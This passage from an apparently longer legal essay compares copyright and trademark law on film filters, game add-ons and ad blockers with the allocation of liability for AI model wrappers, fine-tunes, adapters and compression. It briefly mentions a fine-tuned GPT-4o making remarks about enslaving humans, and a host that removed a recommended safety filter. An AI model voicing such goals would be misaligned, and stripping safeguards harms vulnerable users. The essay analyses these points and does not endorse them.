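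ClearPlay offered much the same cuts without making any copies or altering the customer's disc. As an ordinary disc played, software in the player followed a list of times at which to mute the sound or jump ahead. Customers chose the kinds of material they wanted to avoid, and ClearPlay's editors decided which moments in each film qualified. The results were uneven. A *New York Times* reviewer found that the software skipped a cyborg bloodlessly opening its own abdomen in *Terminator 3* but showed a hook gouging a character's palms in *The Matrix Reloaded*.

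Studios and directors also sued ClearPlay as part of the same Colorado litigation. Marybeth Peters, then Register of Copyrights and head of the U.S. Copyright Office, expected the copyright claim to fail. In her testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Family Movie Act* (Peters, 2004), she went through the exclusive rights one by one. She reasoned that ClearPlay neither reproduced nor distributed films, and that a family watching a disc in its living room was not performing the film in public.

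The remaining question, whether filtering infringed the right to prepare derivative works, was harder. Congressional reports from 1976 had stated that an improvised performance or a ballet could infringe this right even if nobody ever fixed it. Peters took those remarks to mean public performances. The text of the Copyright Act suggested instead that a derivative work must be fixed, because the Act defines a work as created when it is first fixed in a copy. When a viewer skips a scene in a private home, the altered version is never fixed, and ClearPlay's list of times contained no part of any film. Peters concluded that such filtering was already lawful and that Congress did not need to legislate. She added that her understanding of the products was "admittedly sketchy" and that her answer might change if they turned out to make copies.

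Peters was less comfortable with where this reasoning could lead, because she could imagine technology that added new material to a film, or changed its message, without making a copy. She wanted any new law to expressly prohibit such products, and suggested that Congress reconsider whether fixation should still matter. Congress adopted neither suggestion in the law it passed the next year.

### The Family Movie Act, condition by condition

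The Family Movie Act became law in April 2005, while the Colorado case was still pending. Its copyright exemption, section 110(11) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, covers filtering a film at home and making or supplying technology for doing so. Both must meet several conditions.

The Act protects filtering only when the film plays from an authorized copy, so it doesn't protect a household that filters a pirated film or a company that supplies the household with the pirated film.

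The filtering must also happen during a performance in, or transmitted to, a private household for private home viewing. Streaming can therefore qualify, but a filtered screening in a bar cannot. As Peters had pointed out, an unlicensed public showing infringes copyright whether or not anyone has cut the film.

The exemption applies only if a member of the household does the filtering or directs it, and a company's technology must be designed and marketed for that use. A broadcaster that cuts a film for its whole audience does not qualify. But the household does not have to choose each cut. In August 2005 the Colorado court held that the Act covered ClearPlay's technology, even though ClearPlay's staff had chosen the moments to skip.

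A filter may make only "limited portions" of a film's sound or picture imperceptible, and Congress did not define that phrase. According to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005* (2005), removing 20 minutes from a 100-minute film would easily qualify, even if the cuts removed every violent scene. Senator Orrin Hatch, who sponsored the bill, read the phrase more narrowly, telling the Senate that the portions had to be insubstantial in quality as well as quantity. A two-minute cut that removed the ending of a mystery would be short enough under the committee's reading but might fail Hatch's test. Removing an entire commercial would not qualify under either reading, because copyright law treats each advertisement as a separate motion picture.

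The Act does not limit what kind of material a household may remove. The committee rejected a limit to sex, violence and profanity because it thought favoring some content over other content would raise First Amendment problems. Six members who opposed the bill warned that it would therefore protect a filter that removed concentration camps from documentaries about the Second World War. They noted that ClearPlay had already skipped the racist language of police officers in *The Hurricane*, a film about a Black boxer's wrongful conviction. They also found a company whose technology let viewers of pornographic films skip the non-pornographic scenes.

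The technology also may not create a fixed copy of the altered version. This condition excludes CleanFlicks' method, and the committee wrote that, in its view, companies making such copies were already breaking the law.

Finally, the exemption does not cover adding sound or pictures, whether over the existing content or in its place. A filter may mute a curse or skip a nude scene, but the exemption does not let it dub in a milder word or paint clothes on the actors. Someone who makes such additions loses the Act's protection but has not necessarily infringed. A court would have to decide the case under other copyright rules and defenses, which the Act leaves unchanged.

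### Whose name is on the altered version

The directors objected that a filtered film still carries its director's name, though the director has not approved the cuts. The copyright analysis barely addressed this complaint. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to object to distortions of their work that would harm their honor or reputation. American law protects that interest only in part. Directors had therefore sued ClearPlay under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. That section prohibits misleading claims about the origin of goods and services.

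The best-known decision on this harm is *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies*, from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 1976. The comedy group Monty Python had written scripts for the BBC under a contract that gave the BBC little freedom to change them. ABC acquired American rights through a distributor and broadcast three half-hour programs as a single special in October 1975. It cut 24 of the 90 minutes to make room for commercials and to remove material it considered offensive. Some cuts removed the climax of a sketch. Monty Python sued to stop ABC from broadcasting a second special edited in the same way.

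The appeals court held that Monty Python was likely to win on two grounds. Under copyright law, the BBC could not pass on a right to edit that it did not have. Under the Lanham Act, ABC had misrepresented who was responsible for the program by presenting a mangled version as Monty Python's work, and viewers who disliked it would blame the group.

The judges disagreed about whether a disclaimer would have been enough. Judge Murray Gurfein, who agreed with the majority on copyright, thought that the Lanham Act dealt with false descriptions and did not protect artistic integrity, so a clear statement that ABC had done the editing would have satisfied it. The majority doubted that a few words could undo the impression a broadcast makes, because viewers had no complete version for comparison and some would tune in after the disclaimer.

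In 2005 Congress adopted a solution close to Gurfein's in the Family Movie Act. The Act protects filtering from trademark claims separately from copyright claims, but companies get the trademark protection only if their technology shows a clear and conspicuous notice at the start of each performance that the film differs from the one its director or copyright holder intended. The House committee thought a large on-screen message, like the FBI piracy warnings on DVDs, would be enough. The notice requirement applies to technology made more than 180 days after the Act took effect.

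The notice rule is modest. It applies to whoever makes or licenses the filtering technology, not to households that use it. The notice must disclose that somebody altered the film, but need not identify who did it or what they removed. A manufacturer that omits the notice loses its trademark exemption but keeps its copyright exemption, which has no notice requirement. The omission does not automatically make the manufacturer liable under trademark law, because the Act bars courts from treating a missing notice as a sign of infringement.

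A notice makes more sense for ClearPlay than it did for ABC, because ClearPlay's customers had paid for the cuts, while ABC's audience had not asked for them. Peters concluded that home filtering did not violate directors' moral rights (an author's rights over attribution and integrity), partly because the viewer wanted the omissions and knew that the director had not agreed to them. She also noted that the filter only removed material, and that no altered copy could reach someone who took it for the original. She still thought that directors had a legitimate artistic reason to complain.

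The committee had less sympathy. It observed that companies already cut films for airlines and television, with or without the director's consent, and that no director had been willing to testify. As the dissenting members pointed out, though, a director usually makes the cuts for airline and television versions and so keeps some control, which ClearPlay did not offer.

The Lanham Act half of *Gilliam* has also been less secure since 2003, when the Supreme Court narrowed section 43(a) of that act in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, a case about a company that reissued an old television series as its own work. Peters called the decision ill-considered, but she thought it left little chance of a successful Lanham Act claim against home filtering. *Dastar* does not weaken the copyright half of *Gilliam*, which rests on the terms of a license.

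### Why VidAngel lost

VidAngel streamed filtered films and argued that the Family Movie Act protected it. It bought discs of each film, broke the encryption on one and copied the film to a computer. It split the copy into segments, tagged them using more than 80 categories of objectionable content and stored them on cloud servers. Each customer chose at least one category to filter, and VidAngel streamed the film with the matching segments removed or muted. It discarded the muted segments after each viewing.

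VidAngel nominally sold each customer a disc for $20, kept the disc in its vault, and let the customer sell it back the next day for $19. According to *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* (2017), by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 99.6 percent of customers sold their titles back after an average of five hours. VidAngel had mailed out only four discs. It advertised itself as a $1 streaming service and offered recent films that licensed services could not yet stream.

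VidAngel argued that it complied with the Act, which forbids making a fixed copy of the altered version and requires an authorized copy as the source. It kept only unaltered segments, and it had started from a disc that it had lawfully bought. The court rejected this reading, holding that the filtered stream itself has to come from an authorized copy. VidAngel's streams came from a file that it had made without permission, and for a time it had let customers choose the credits as their only filter. The court observed that nearly all film piracy starts from a legitimate copy somewhere, so under VidAngel's reading anyone could run an unlicensed streaming service by filtering out the credits.

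The court also rejected VidAngel's fair use defense. VidAngel argued that omissions could transform a film by affirming viewers' religious convictions, and the court replied that "Star Wars is still Star Wars" without Princess Leia's bikini scene. VidAngel also said that 51 percent of its customers would not have watched their films unfiltered, but the court saw the other 49 percent as evidence that the service replaced ordinary sales and rentals. VidAngel had probably also violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by breaking the encryption on the discs.

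The 2017 decision upheld a preliminary injunction, so it settled only that the studios were likely to win. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises Inc. v. VidAngel Inc* (2019) reports that a district court later found VidAngel liable without a trial. A jury then awarded the studios about $62.4 million. VidAngel would have infringed even if it had streamed the same files uncut, because it had no license and filtering did not remove the need for one. Thompson Coburn's *9th Circuit's VidAngel decision vindicates lawful video filtering service* presents the 2017 ruling as a victory for ClearPlay. The law firm had represented ClearPlay in the appeal, but its point is sound, because the Ninth Circuit used ClearPlay as its example of filtering that the Act allows.

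### Three American cases about game add-ons

Games raise a harder question than films because players are supposed to affect what happens on screen. The earliest leading case is *Midway v. Artic*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided in 1983. Midway owned the rights to the arcade game *Galaxian*. Artic sold a circuit board that arcade owners could install in a *Galaxian* machine to make the game run faster. The court held that the faster game was a derivative work and that Midway was entitled to a preliminary injunction.

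The court's reason was mostly economic. A record played at the wrong speed has little separate value, but players found a faster video game more exciting, and arcades could earn more from it. The court thought the profits from such a product should go to the owner of the original. It admitted that it had to stretch the statutory definition of a derivative work to reach this result.

Nintendo tried a similar argument against the Game Genie and lost. The toy company Lewis Galoob sold this device, which sat between a game cartridge and Nintendo's console. As the game ran, the Game Genie intercepted a byte of data from the cartridge and substituted another value. Changing the byte that recorded the number of lives, for example, could give the player's character more of them. Players could change up to three features at a time. The device did not alter the cartridge, and its effects disappeared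 when the player switched the console off.

In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the Game Genie's altered displays were not derivative works. The court reasoned that a derivative work need not be fixed but must incorporate the original in some "concrete or permanent form," which the displays did not do. The device produced nothing by itself and could not replace a Nintendo cartridge. The court also upheld a finding of fair use, since families who had bought the games were entitled to enjoy them in their own way at home.

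The Game Genie could speed games up too, so the court had to explain why *Midway* did not apply. It pointed out that Artic's chip had largely copied Midway's chip and replaced it, and that arcade owners had made money by offering the altered game to the public. Those differences are real, but the two courts also had different instincts about who should profit from an improvement, and the Ninth Circuit warned that stretching the definition of a derivative work further would discourage innovation.

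*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) shows the limits of *Galoob*. FormGen's game *Duke Nukem 3D* came with a tool for designing new levels, and the company encouraged players to share their designs for free. Micro Star downloaded 300 of these levels and sold them on a disc called *Nuke It*. The files contained none of FormGen's artwork, only instructions about which items from the game's art library should appear and where. Customers needed the original game to use the files, which left that game unchanged.

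Micro Star argued that its disc was therefore just like the Game Genie. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the disc permanently stored level files that described the resulting scenes in exact detail. The court compared the files to sheet music, which can infringe the copyright in a song although it makes no sound. The levels were also new stories about FormGen's hero, and only FormGen had the right to make sequels. The court rejected Micro Star's fair use defense because the company was selling the levels for profit.

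Judge Alex Kozinski explained the difference from *Galoob* by imagining a sheet of pink cellophane over a television. Someone who watches through it sees an altered program but creates no derivative work, while recording the pink picture does create one. Kozinski also noted that the level files would not have infringed if another game could have used them to tell a different story with its own characters and scenery.

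An add-on can infringe even when it is a separate file and leaves the original intact. Leaving the original intact had helped the makers of the Game Genie, but the decision in *Micro Star* depended on what the file contained and whose story it told.

### Sony v. Datel and the German ad-blocker case

In European law, disputes over these products are usually about what counts as part of the program, since the EU's Software Directive gives the owner of a computer program the exclusive right to alter it. Datel sold cheat software for Sony's PlayStation Portable, a handheld console. According to SKW Schwarz's *Action Replay II* (2025), the software let players get around restrictions such as limits on time and available characters. The main example in the lawsuit was a 2009 racing game, *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*.

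Datel's software ran alongside the game and changed the values of its variables, the numbers a running program keeps in the console's temporary memory. It did not change the game's code, so the game carried out its usual instructions on the changed numbers. Sony argued that this amounted to altering its program without permission.

In *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd v Datel Design and Development Ltd* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Sony, holding that the EU's Software Directive does not protect the content of variables that a program stores in memory while running, as long as that content does not allow anyone to reproduce the program or create it later. This is because the Directive protects the author's intellectual creation as expressed in source code, which programmers write, and object code, which machines run, but not what the program does for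 its users. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (the Bundesgerichtshof), which had referred the question, applied the answer on 31 July 2025 and issued a final ruling for Datel.

Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* explains that the EU court declined on procedural grounds to consider a separate directive that protects other works, including a game's pictures and sound. The court therefore left open the question decided in *Galoob*, whether the altered display infringed. The commentary also notes that the court recognized a program's internal structure as protected, which could give software companies new arguments in later cases.

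On the day that Sony lost, the Bundesgerichtshof let the publisher Axel Springer's copyright lawsuit continue against Eyeo, the company behind the browser extension Adblock Plus. Springer had first tried to ban ad blockers under competition law, but finally lost in 2018. It then sued under copyright law and lost in a Hamburg regional court in 2022 and on appeal in 2023.

Springer's case depends on how a browser displays a web page. The browser downloads a file from the publisher and builds temporary structures from it: a tree of the page's elements, rules for how they look, and a combined plan for drawing the page. Adblock Plus interferes at this stage and leaves the downloaded file unchanged. It either stops the browser from fetching an advertisement or hides the advertisement after the browser fetches it.

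The Hamburg appeals court considered this an interference with the running of a program, not a change to its substance. Springer replied that the temporary structures contain executable commands and are expressions of its program, so its rights extend to the code that its program generates.

In *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof set aside this part of the appeals judgment without deciding who was right, because the lower court had never clearly identified the protected program. That court had also contradicted itself by finding that Adblock Plus affected only the program's execution while accepting that the ad blocker blocked some commands, overwrote others and actively changed code. It had ignored Springer's argument that browsers run on bytecode, an intermediate form of code that the browser translates into instructions for the processor.

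The Hamburg court must now determine whether the page contains or generates protected code. It must also consider Springer's argument that this case differs from Datel. Datel changed numbers that a program used, but Springer contends that Eyeo changes the program's own instructions, so the program no longer runs as written. If the court finds that the ad blocker alters protected code, it must then examine whether Springer owns the relevant rights, whether Springer consented, whether a statutory exception applies, and whether Eyeo is responsible for what happens in its users' browsers.

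The case still appears to be pending in Hamburg as of December 2026. In its own response, *German court decision*, eyeo blames "technicalities" for the delay. That understates the problem, because the technical question of whether a structure in memory is data or code decides whether Springer has a claim at all.

### What the courts actually decided

Several of these rulings are narrower or less final than people tend to assume when they cite them.

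| Case | What the court decided | How final it was |
|---|---|---|
| *Gilliam* (1976) | Broadcasting heavily cut programs under the writers' name probably infringed copyright and misrepresented their source | Preliminary |
| *Midway* (1983) | A chip that sped up an arcade game probably produced a derivative work | Preliminary |
| *Galoob* (1992) | Temporary changes to a game's display were not a derivative work, and were fair use in any case | Final |
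| *Micro Star* (1998) | Stored levels for another company's game were probably derivative works | Preliminary |
| CleanFlicks (2006) | Selling edited discs infringed the rights to reproduce and distribute, but not the derivative-work right | Permanent injunction |
| VidAngel (2017) | The Family Movie Act probably did not cover streams from an unauthorized copy | Preliminary; studios won in 2019 |
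| *Sony v. Datel* (2024) | The Software Directive does not protect the content of variables in memory | Binding interpretation; Datel won in 2025 |
| Axel Springer v. Eyeo (2025) | The lower court had not properly identified the protected program | Back in Hamburg |

Most of these disputes were about whether a company needed the owner's permission to change a work or to sell something that changed it. *Gilliam* and the directors' claim against ClearPlay also concerned whose name could appear on the result. None of the people suing had been hurt by an altered film or game. Any money paid went to businesses. The studios won a jury award against VidAngel, and Galoob collected a $15 million bond from Nintendo for sales it lost while a court order kept the Game Genie off the market.

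The quality of the alteration hardly mattered either. In 2016 a mistaken entry in one of Adblock Plus's lists made the software hide some of the journalism on a Springer website along with the advertisements. Springer complained about this too, but the Hamburg appeals court held that the mistake made no relevant difference, because hiding an article affected the temporary structures in the same way as hiding an advertisement. That reasoning is reasonable for a question about copying and altering code, but it would not address the harm to a reader who missed a product recall because of the same mistake.

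The Family Movie Act has the same limit. Suppose a household filter skips a scene in a home-repair film that warns viewers to shut off the electricity, and a viewer gets a shock. The Act protects the filter's maker from the studio's copyright claim and, with the right notice, from a trademark claim. It neither exempts the maker from a claim by the injured viewer nor gives the viewer a right to compensation.

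## Whether the filter-versus-copy distinction fits AI models

The film cases suggest a simple way to divide responsibility for AI models. ClearPlay left the disc alone and changed only what one household saw, while CleanFlicks made new discs. An integrator looks like ClearPlay and a modifier looks like CleanFlicks. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A wrapper leaves the original model intact, while fine-tuning makes a new, fixed version of it.
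2. Whoever fixes a new version is the author of whatever that version newly does.
3. Whoever runs a filter answers for the filtered performance, not for the work beneath it.

Responsibility should therefore move further from the original developer toward a modifier than toward an integrator.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, though parts of it are familiar. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) uses a term from copyright, calling a fine-tuned model a derivative of the model it started from. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Leyi Zhang, 2026) argues that the law should stop treating fine-tuning as ordinary use because fine-tuning restructures a model's capabilities and risks.

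Other writers reject the distinction between changing a model's weights and wrapping the model. Wang and colleagues hold that fine-tuning a model and integrating it into an application both "morph" the product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, puts routine fine-tuning, prompt writing and retrieval in the same category, and none of these changes would relieve the original developer of liability. Only a change that caused the harm and whose effects the developer could not reasonably have foreseen would do so.

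### An intact file can behave like a changed one

Wrapping a model and fine-tuning a copy of it both leave the original model intact. Similarly, CleanFlicks bought an unedited original for every disc it edited. Fine-tuning adds a second set of weights, but a wrapper can be just as fixed, since a system prompt is a text file that somebody wrote and saved, and it is loaded before every conversation. In that respect it resembles the level files in *Micro Star*, which probably infringed although they left the game unchanged.

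Whether the file has changed is also a poor indication of how much the behavior has changed. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle score rose by 37 points when its harness changed, which is more than many fine-tunes achieve. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes automatic prompt rewriting as an increasingly practical alternative to light fine-tuning, although the results vary between tasks and models.

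There is a mathematical reason why the two can substitute for each other. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved that a change to the weights can reproduce the effect of a prompt exactly. Take one table of weights, W, in one layer of the model. Let z be the list of numbers that reaches W when the model processes a fragment of text without the prompt, and let z′ be the list that reaches it with the prompt. Now add this to W:

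ΔW = W(z′ − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Here zᵀ is z written as a row, and ‖z‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the new table by z gives

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + W(z′ − z) = Wz′

so the layer without the prompt calculates what the original layer would have calculated with it. ΔW has only one independent row, which makes it the same kind of object as an adapter with r = 1. The full proof also adjusts a list of scaling numbers and repeats the procedure layer by layer. The researchers tested it on two small versions of Google's Gemma 3, using a prompt that asked for a Martian weather forecast from an annoyed robot. The patched model, which never saw the prompt, produced the same text with nearly identical probabilities.

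The premise still identifies a real difference between prompting and fine-tuning, which is how long a change lasts and how widely it applies. The patch works for one fragment of text, and the researchers had to calculate a new one for each fragment the model generated. A fine-tune is a single change that applies to every conversation. This difference may shrink, however. Goldwaser and colleagues cite a proposal for combining the temporary patches into one reusable patch. Doing so would turn a prompt into a fine-tune, much as Judge Kozinski's viewer could record the pink picture.

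Developers can also design the weights and the prompt together. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes alternating between training the weights and improving the prompt. The resulting model reached 21.2 percent accuracy with the prompt developed alongside it and 17.9 percent with a prompt that had worked well for the base model. Optimizing the prompt only before training, or only after it, did not reproduce the result of alternating. If a product built this way harmed someone, it would make little sense to hold its maker to one standard for the weights and a more lenient one for the prompt.

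A rule that depended on the technique would also be easy to avoid. Wang and colleagues describe how European legislation targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce similar traits with similar or greater risks. If modifiers carried heavier duties than integrators, companies would have a reason to move the same instructions from the weights to a prompt.

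### Fixing a new version does not make someone its author

The film cases don't support the claim about authorship. Judge Matsch held CleanFlicks liable for copying and distributing films while finding that its edits had added nothing new. A Chinese court likewise held a user liable for an adapter without treating the user as its author in copyright law. In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* (2025), the user had trained and published an adapter that generated pictures of Medusa, a character from the series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court held that the user had infringed the owner's rights to reproduce the character and communicate it online. According to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), the user had to pay 50,000 yuan. But the court found no infringement of the right of adaptation,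 and it held that the user had contributed too little creative input for the adapter or its pictures to count as protected works.

Authorship also poorly describes what most modifiers do. CleanFlicks' editors knew every cut they had made, whereas a modifier chooses training data and settings and then finds out what the model has learned. The people who trained GPT-4o on insecure code did not write its remarks about enslaving humans, and they could not have found those remarks in the training examples.

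A narrower version of the premise still holds. Whoever makes a new version is usually the first person able to test it, and should have to find out what it does before giving it to others. Zhang's proposal comes close to this by imposing a duty of care throughout fine-tuning. It would judge new capabilities by an objective standard of foreseeability, so a modifier could not excuse itself by saying it had never thought about the risk. In case A, only the clinic could have tested its chatbot on messages from suicidal patients before launch.

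The same reasoning applies to the clinic in case B, which is a problem for the analogy. The clinic wrote a prompt telling the model how to behave as a counselor, and it was the first to have the finished combination. The reasons for holding modifiers responsible therefore seem to apply equally well to integrators.

### With a model, the performance is all there is

People can judge a film separately from a filtered showing of it, because anyone who wants to know whether the director is to blame for a missing scene can watch the original the studio released. A model's users see only replies, and every reply comes from the weights and the wrapper together. If integrators answer for "the performance," they answer for everything their users see. Taken literally, the premise about filters gives integrators a great deal of responsibility, which is the opposite of what the argument needs.

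Film filters only remove material, while the instructions, retrieved documents and tools given to an AI model add it. At worst, a cut misleads by omission, but everything left on the screen came from the film. A system prompt can have a model pose as a doctor, and a tool can let it delete a company's records. The Family Movie Act's exemption also depends on this difference, because it doesn't cover added sound or pictures.

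Gansheimer (2006), in *The Family Entertainment and Copyright Act and Its Consequences and Implications*, called such products "filtering plus," using the example of MovieMask, software that could draw a digital corset on Kate Winslet's nude character in *Titanic* as the film played. Gansheimer expected courts to treat the altered film as a derivative work because MovieMask stored the new material and could replay it with the film, like the *Micro Star* levels. On that view, only filters that block or delete are comparable to ClearPlay, while filters that rewrite replies, and most of the other things integrators add, are comparable to MovieMask.

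Films are also finished before anyone filters them. ClearPlay's staff could watch all of *Terminator 3*, decide on each cut and check the result. An integrator can't do this, because the replies don't exist until users write to the model, and a small change to the prompt may alter all of them. It can only test a sample. That is a reason to be lenient about a failure that reasonable testing would have missed. A modifier has the same problem and should get the same leniency.

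Finally, ClearPlay's customers wanted a filter. Gansheimer points out that a customer could adjust fourteen settings for each film or switch the filter off. Peters had relied on this kind of choice in her analysis of directors' moral rights. The patients in case B have no such settings. They can't read the system prompt, and they may not know that a filter is removing every mention of a medication dose. They are closer to ABC's Monty Python viewers.

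### Permission settles a different question

The studios sued because nobody had asked their permission. If they had given CleanFlicks a license, the same discs would have been lawful. Open-weight licenses usually give anyone permission in advance to fine-tune the model and share the result, though often on conditions. Lack of permission, the central issue in the film cases, is therefore not an issue for most modifiers.

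Permission to modify a model determines what the modifier owes the original developer, not what either of them owes an injured patient. Giving permission may also leave the developer with some responsibility, since it invited the change. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a modification doesn't count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew, or should have known, that releasing the model would enable it.

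Copyright lawyers have never fully agreed on how much fixation matters. Slavitt (2005), in *Fixation of Derivative Works in a Tangible Medium*, called the Family Movie Act bad law and argued that "the functional equivalent of fixation" should be enough for a derivative work. Slavitt also discusses *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer*, a 1993 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that loading a program into a computer's working memory makes a fixed copy, even though the copy disappears when the machine is switched off. By that standard, an adapter and its base model that sit in a server's memory for weeks could be a fixed version even if nobody saves a merged file. Using the filter-versus-copy distinction to assign responsibility for AI therefore carries over the dispute about where to draw the line.

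### Changes that are neither a filter nor a copy

These difficulties matter more because many changes are neither plainly a wrapper nor plainly a retrained copy. Duan (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, mapped how models on Hugging Face depend on one another. Fine-tunes, the simple case, made up 50 percent of the links. The awkward cases were almost as common, with adapters at 33 percent, compressed versions at 10 percent and merges at 4 percent.

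**The adapter in case C.** The hobbyist's file leaves the base model intact, and each user decides whether to load it, as with a film filter. But it consists of trained weights and changes the model's calculations, so whether it counts as a filter or a copy depends on which of these facts one picks. Suppose a user merges the adapter into the base model and saves the result. Apart from rounding, the merged model gives the same replies as the base model with the adapter loaded, but the user has made a new fixed version. It would be odd if merging moved responsibility from the hobbyist, who chose the training data, to a user who did not change the model's behavior. The hobbyist should answer for the adapter's foreseeable effects in either form.

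The hosts of adapters raise a similar issue. In 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable for contributory copyright infringement over adapters that reproduced the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court put weight on the adapters' reliability. Ordinary image generation is unpredictable, but a user who loaded one of these adapters could get a recognizable Ultraman every time, so the platform should have foreseen the infringement. It had also promoted the adapters on its homepage, earned money from memberships and told users that it would not review their uploads. The platform in the Shanghai case had a complaint system, removed the infringing adapters promptly and improved its screening, and the court did not hold it liable. The two platforms hosted the same kind of file but differed in what they could foresee and what they did about it.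 Although these were copyright cases, an approach based on those differences would apply to physical harm much better than a test based on fixation.

In case D, the hosting company runs the original weights and has removed the output filter that the developer recommended for exactly this situation, so it is neither a modifier nor a filter operator. It must still answer for removing that safeguard, even though a company that shows a film uncut has nothing to answer for. ClearPlay could only reduce what viewers saw, whereas removing an output filter increases what users can see. If the filter would have caught the reply, the company's decision contributed to the harm as directly as a fine-tune would have. The app firm's share of responsibility depends partly on whether anybody told it that the filter was gone.

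**Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers.** Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. Lawfare describes OpenAI's process, in which customers upload training data that must stay on OpenAI's servers and may not include certain material, such as child sexual abuse images. The developer makes the modified copy of its own model, but the customer chooses the training examples and never possesses the result. Calling either one the modifier doesn't help much, because they control different things. The customer knows what the product is for, while the developer can inspect the data, test the new version and switch it off. The developer therefore has far more power over this fine-tune than over one that a stranger makes from downloaded weights, and should answer for more of what it does.

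Activation steering changes a model's activations at run time by adding a list of numbers, v, to the output of one of its layers. Where the layer would have calculated Wx, it now calculates Wx + v. The operator can keep v in separate software, which makes it a wrapper, or save it in the model file as an extra term for that layer, which makes the file a modified model. The model gives the same replies either way, so a distinction that depends on where v is stored cannot be a good guide to who should answer for its effects. *Learning without training* (2025) also links steering to small edits of the weights, through the same mathematics that links prompts to such edits.

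**Compression.** People shrink models by rounding the weights. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. Every weight may change slightly, and the result is a new fixed version, so the analogy would treat whoever did the rounding like a clinic that retrained the model on its own transcripts. But the person rounding the weights meant to leave the behavior alone. If rounding weakens the model's crisis responses, that person caused the change without intending it and may not have noticed. A rounded model can give a different answer to a critical question, whereas a low-quality copy of a film is still recognizably the same film. It would be a modest and sensible duty to compare the compressed version with the original on the important tests and label it as compressed.

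### An original to test against and a notice of what changed

Two ideas from the film cases are still useful. The first is that an intact original is valuable. Investigators who suspect a wrapper can remove it and rerun the conversation, as Hacker and Holweg propose for tracing faults. This is the strongest point in favor of the analogy, but it depends more on whether someone preserved the right versions than on whether the change was a wrapper or a fine-tune. A clinic that fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps both files can rerun either of them years later. A firm that wraps a closed model may be unable to rerun it once the developer withdraws that version, and the firm's own prompt may have changed dozens of times since the harm occurred. Fixed copies can therefore be better evidence than wrappers. Modifiers should keep their base models, and integrators should keep dated records of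 their prompts, filters and tools.

The other idea is notice that a work has been altered, like the on-screen message that the Family Movie Act encourages. A similar notice for models would warn the public that the first maker's tests and reputation may not apply to the altered version. It would also keep the first maker from being blamed for changes it never saw.

The principle should apply to wrappers as well as weights whenever a change affects something people would expect from the original. A useful notice would also have to include more than the Act requires. It should identify the base model and whoever changed it, describe the change, and list any safeguards that the change removed or that nobody retested. In case D, the hosting company sells the model under its original name. The name is accurate for the weights, but it gives the app firm no reason to suspect that the recommended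 filter is missing. The hosting company could add one line to the listing telling the firm to install its own filter.

Modifiers can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding the original model. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, a commentary on AI licensing, recounts how the coding company Cursor promoted a new model without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. An outside developer discovered this within hours from Cursor's API responses, and a Cursor co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed it. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership, but Cursor's customers still lacked the information they would have needed to look up known faults in the base model.

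The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that under the EU AI Act, a fine-tune can be too small to legally create a new model. Arguably, nobody then has to update the model's documentation, even though the new training data may have changed its biases and risks. Zhang would close such gaps in existing rules by requiring fine-tuners to disclose risks and keep records.

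Notice has limits, as the majority in *Gilliam* recognized. A person in crisis will not stop to read about a model's origins and could do little with the information. The notice has to reach people who can act on it, such as the app firm choosing a host or the user deciding whether to load the hobbyist's adapter. Notice also should not serve as an excuse. A hosting company that announces it has removed a suicide filter has been honest with its customers, but it has also shown that it knew what it was removing.

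## What open-weight licenses ask of those who build on a model

The license, which gives other people permission to copy, alter and share the weights, is the obvious place for an original developer to require modifiers to disclose what they changed. Some licenses only require modifiers to keep a copyright notice. Others require them to put the developer's brand in the names of their own models, hold every later user to a list of forbidden uses, or cover the developer's losses if somebody sues.

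### The licenses in use

Three common licenses, MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW, allow almost any use. Programmers used MIT and Apache 2.0 for ordinary software long before anyone applied them to model weights. The Linux Foundation published OpenMDW in 2025 for models, with one permission that covers weights, data, documentation and code.

Meta and Google wrote their own terms for Llama 4 and Gemma, each with a separate policy on forbidden uses. The Gemma terms now matter mainly for Gemma 3 and earlier, because Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Meta still uses custom terms. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

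Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) give free access to a model on condition that users obey a list of restrictions. OpenRAIL-M is a widely used version.

The October 2025 text of NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement had rules on ethics and safeguards (NVIDIA, 2025). The Open Model Agreement that the company released in April 2026 has neither and mostly follows Apache 2.0 (NVIDIA, 2026).

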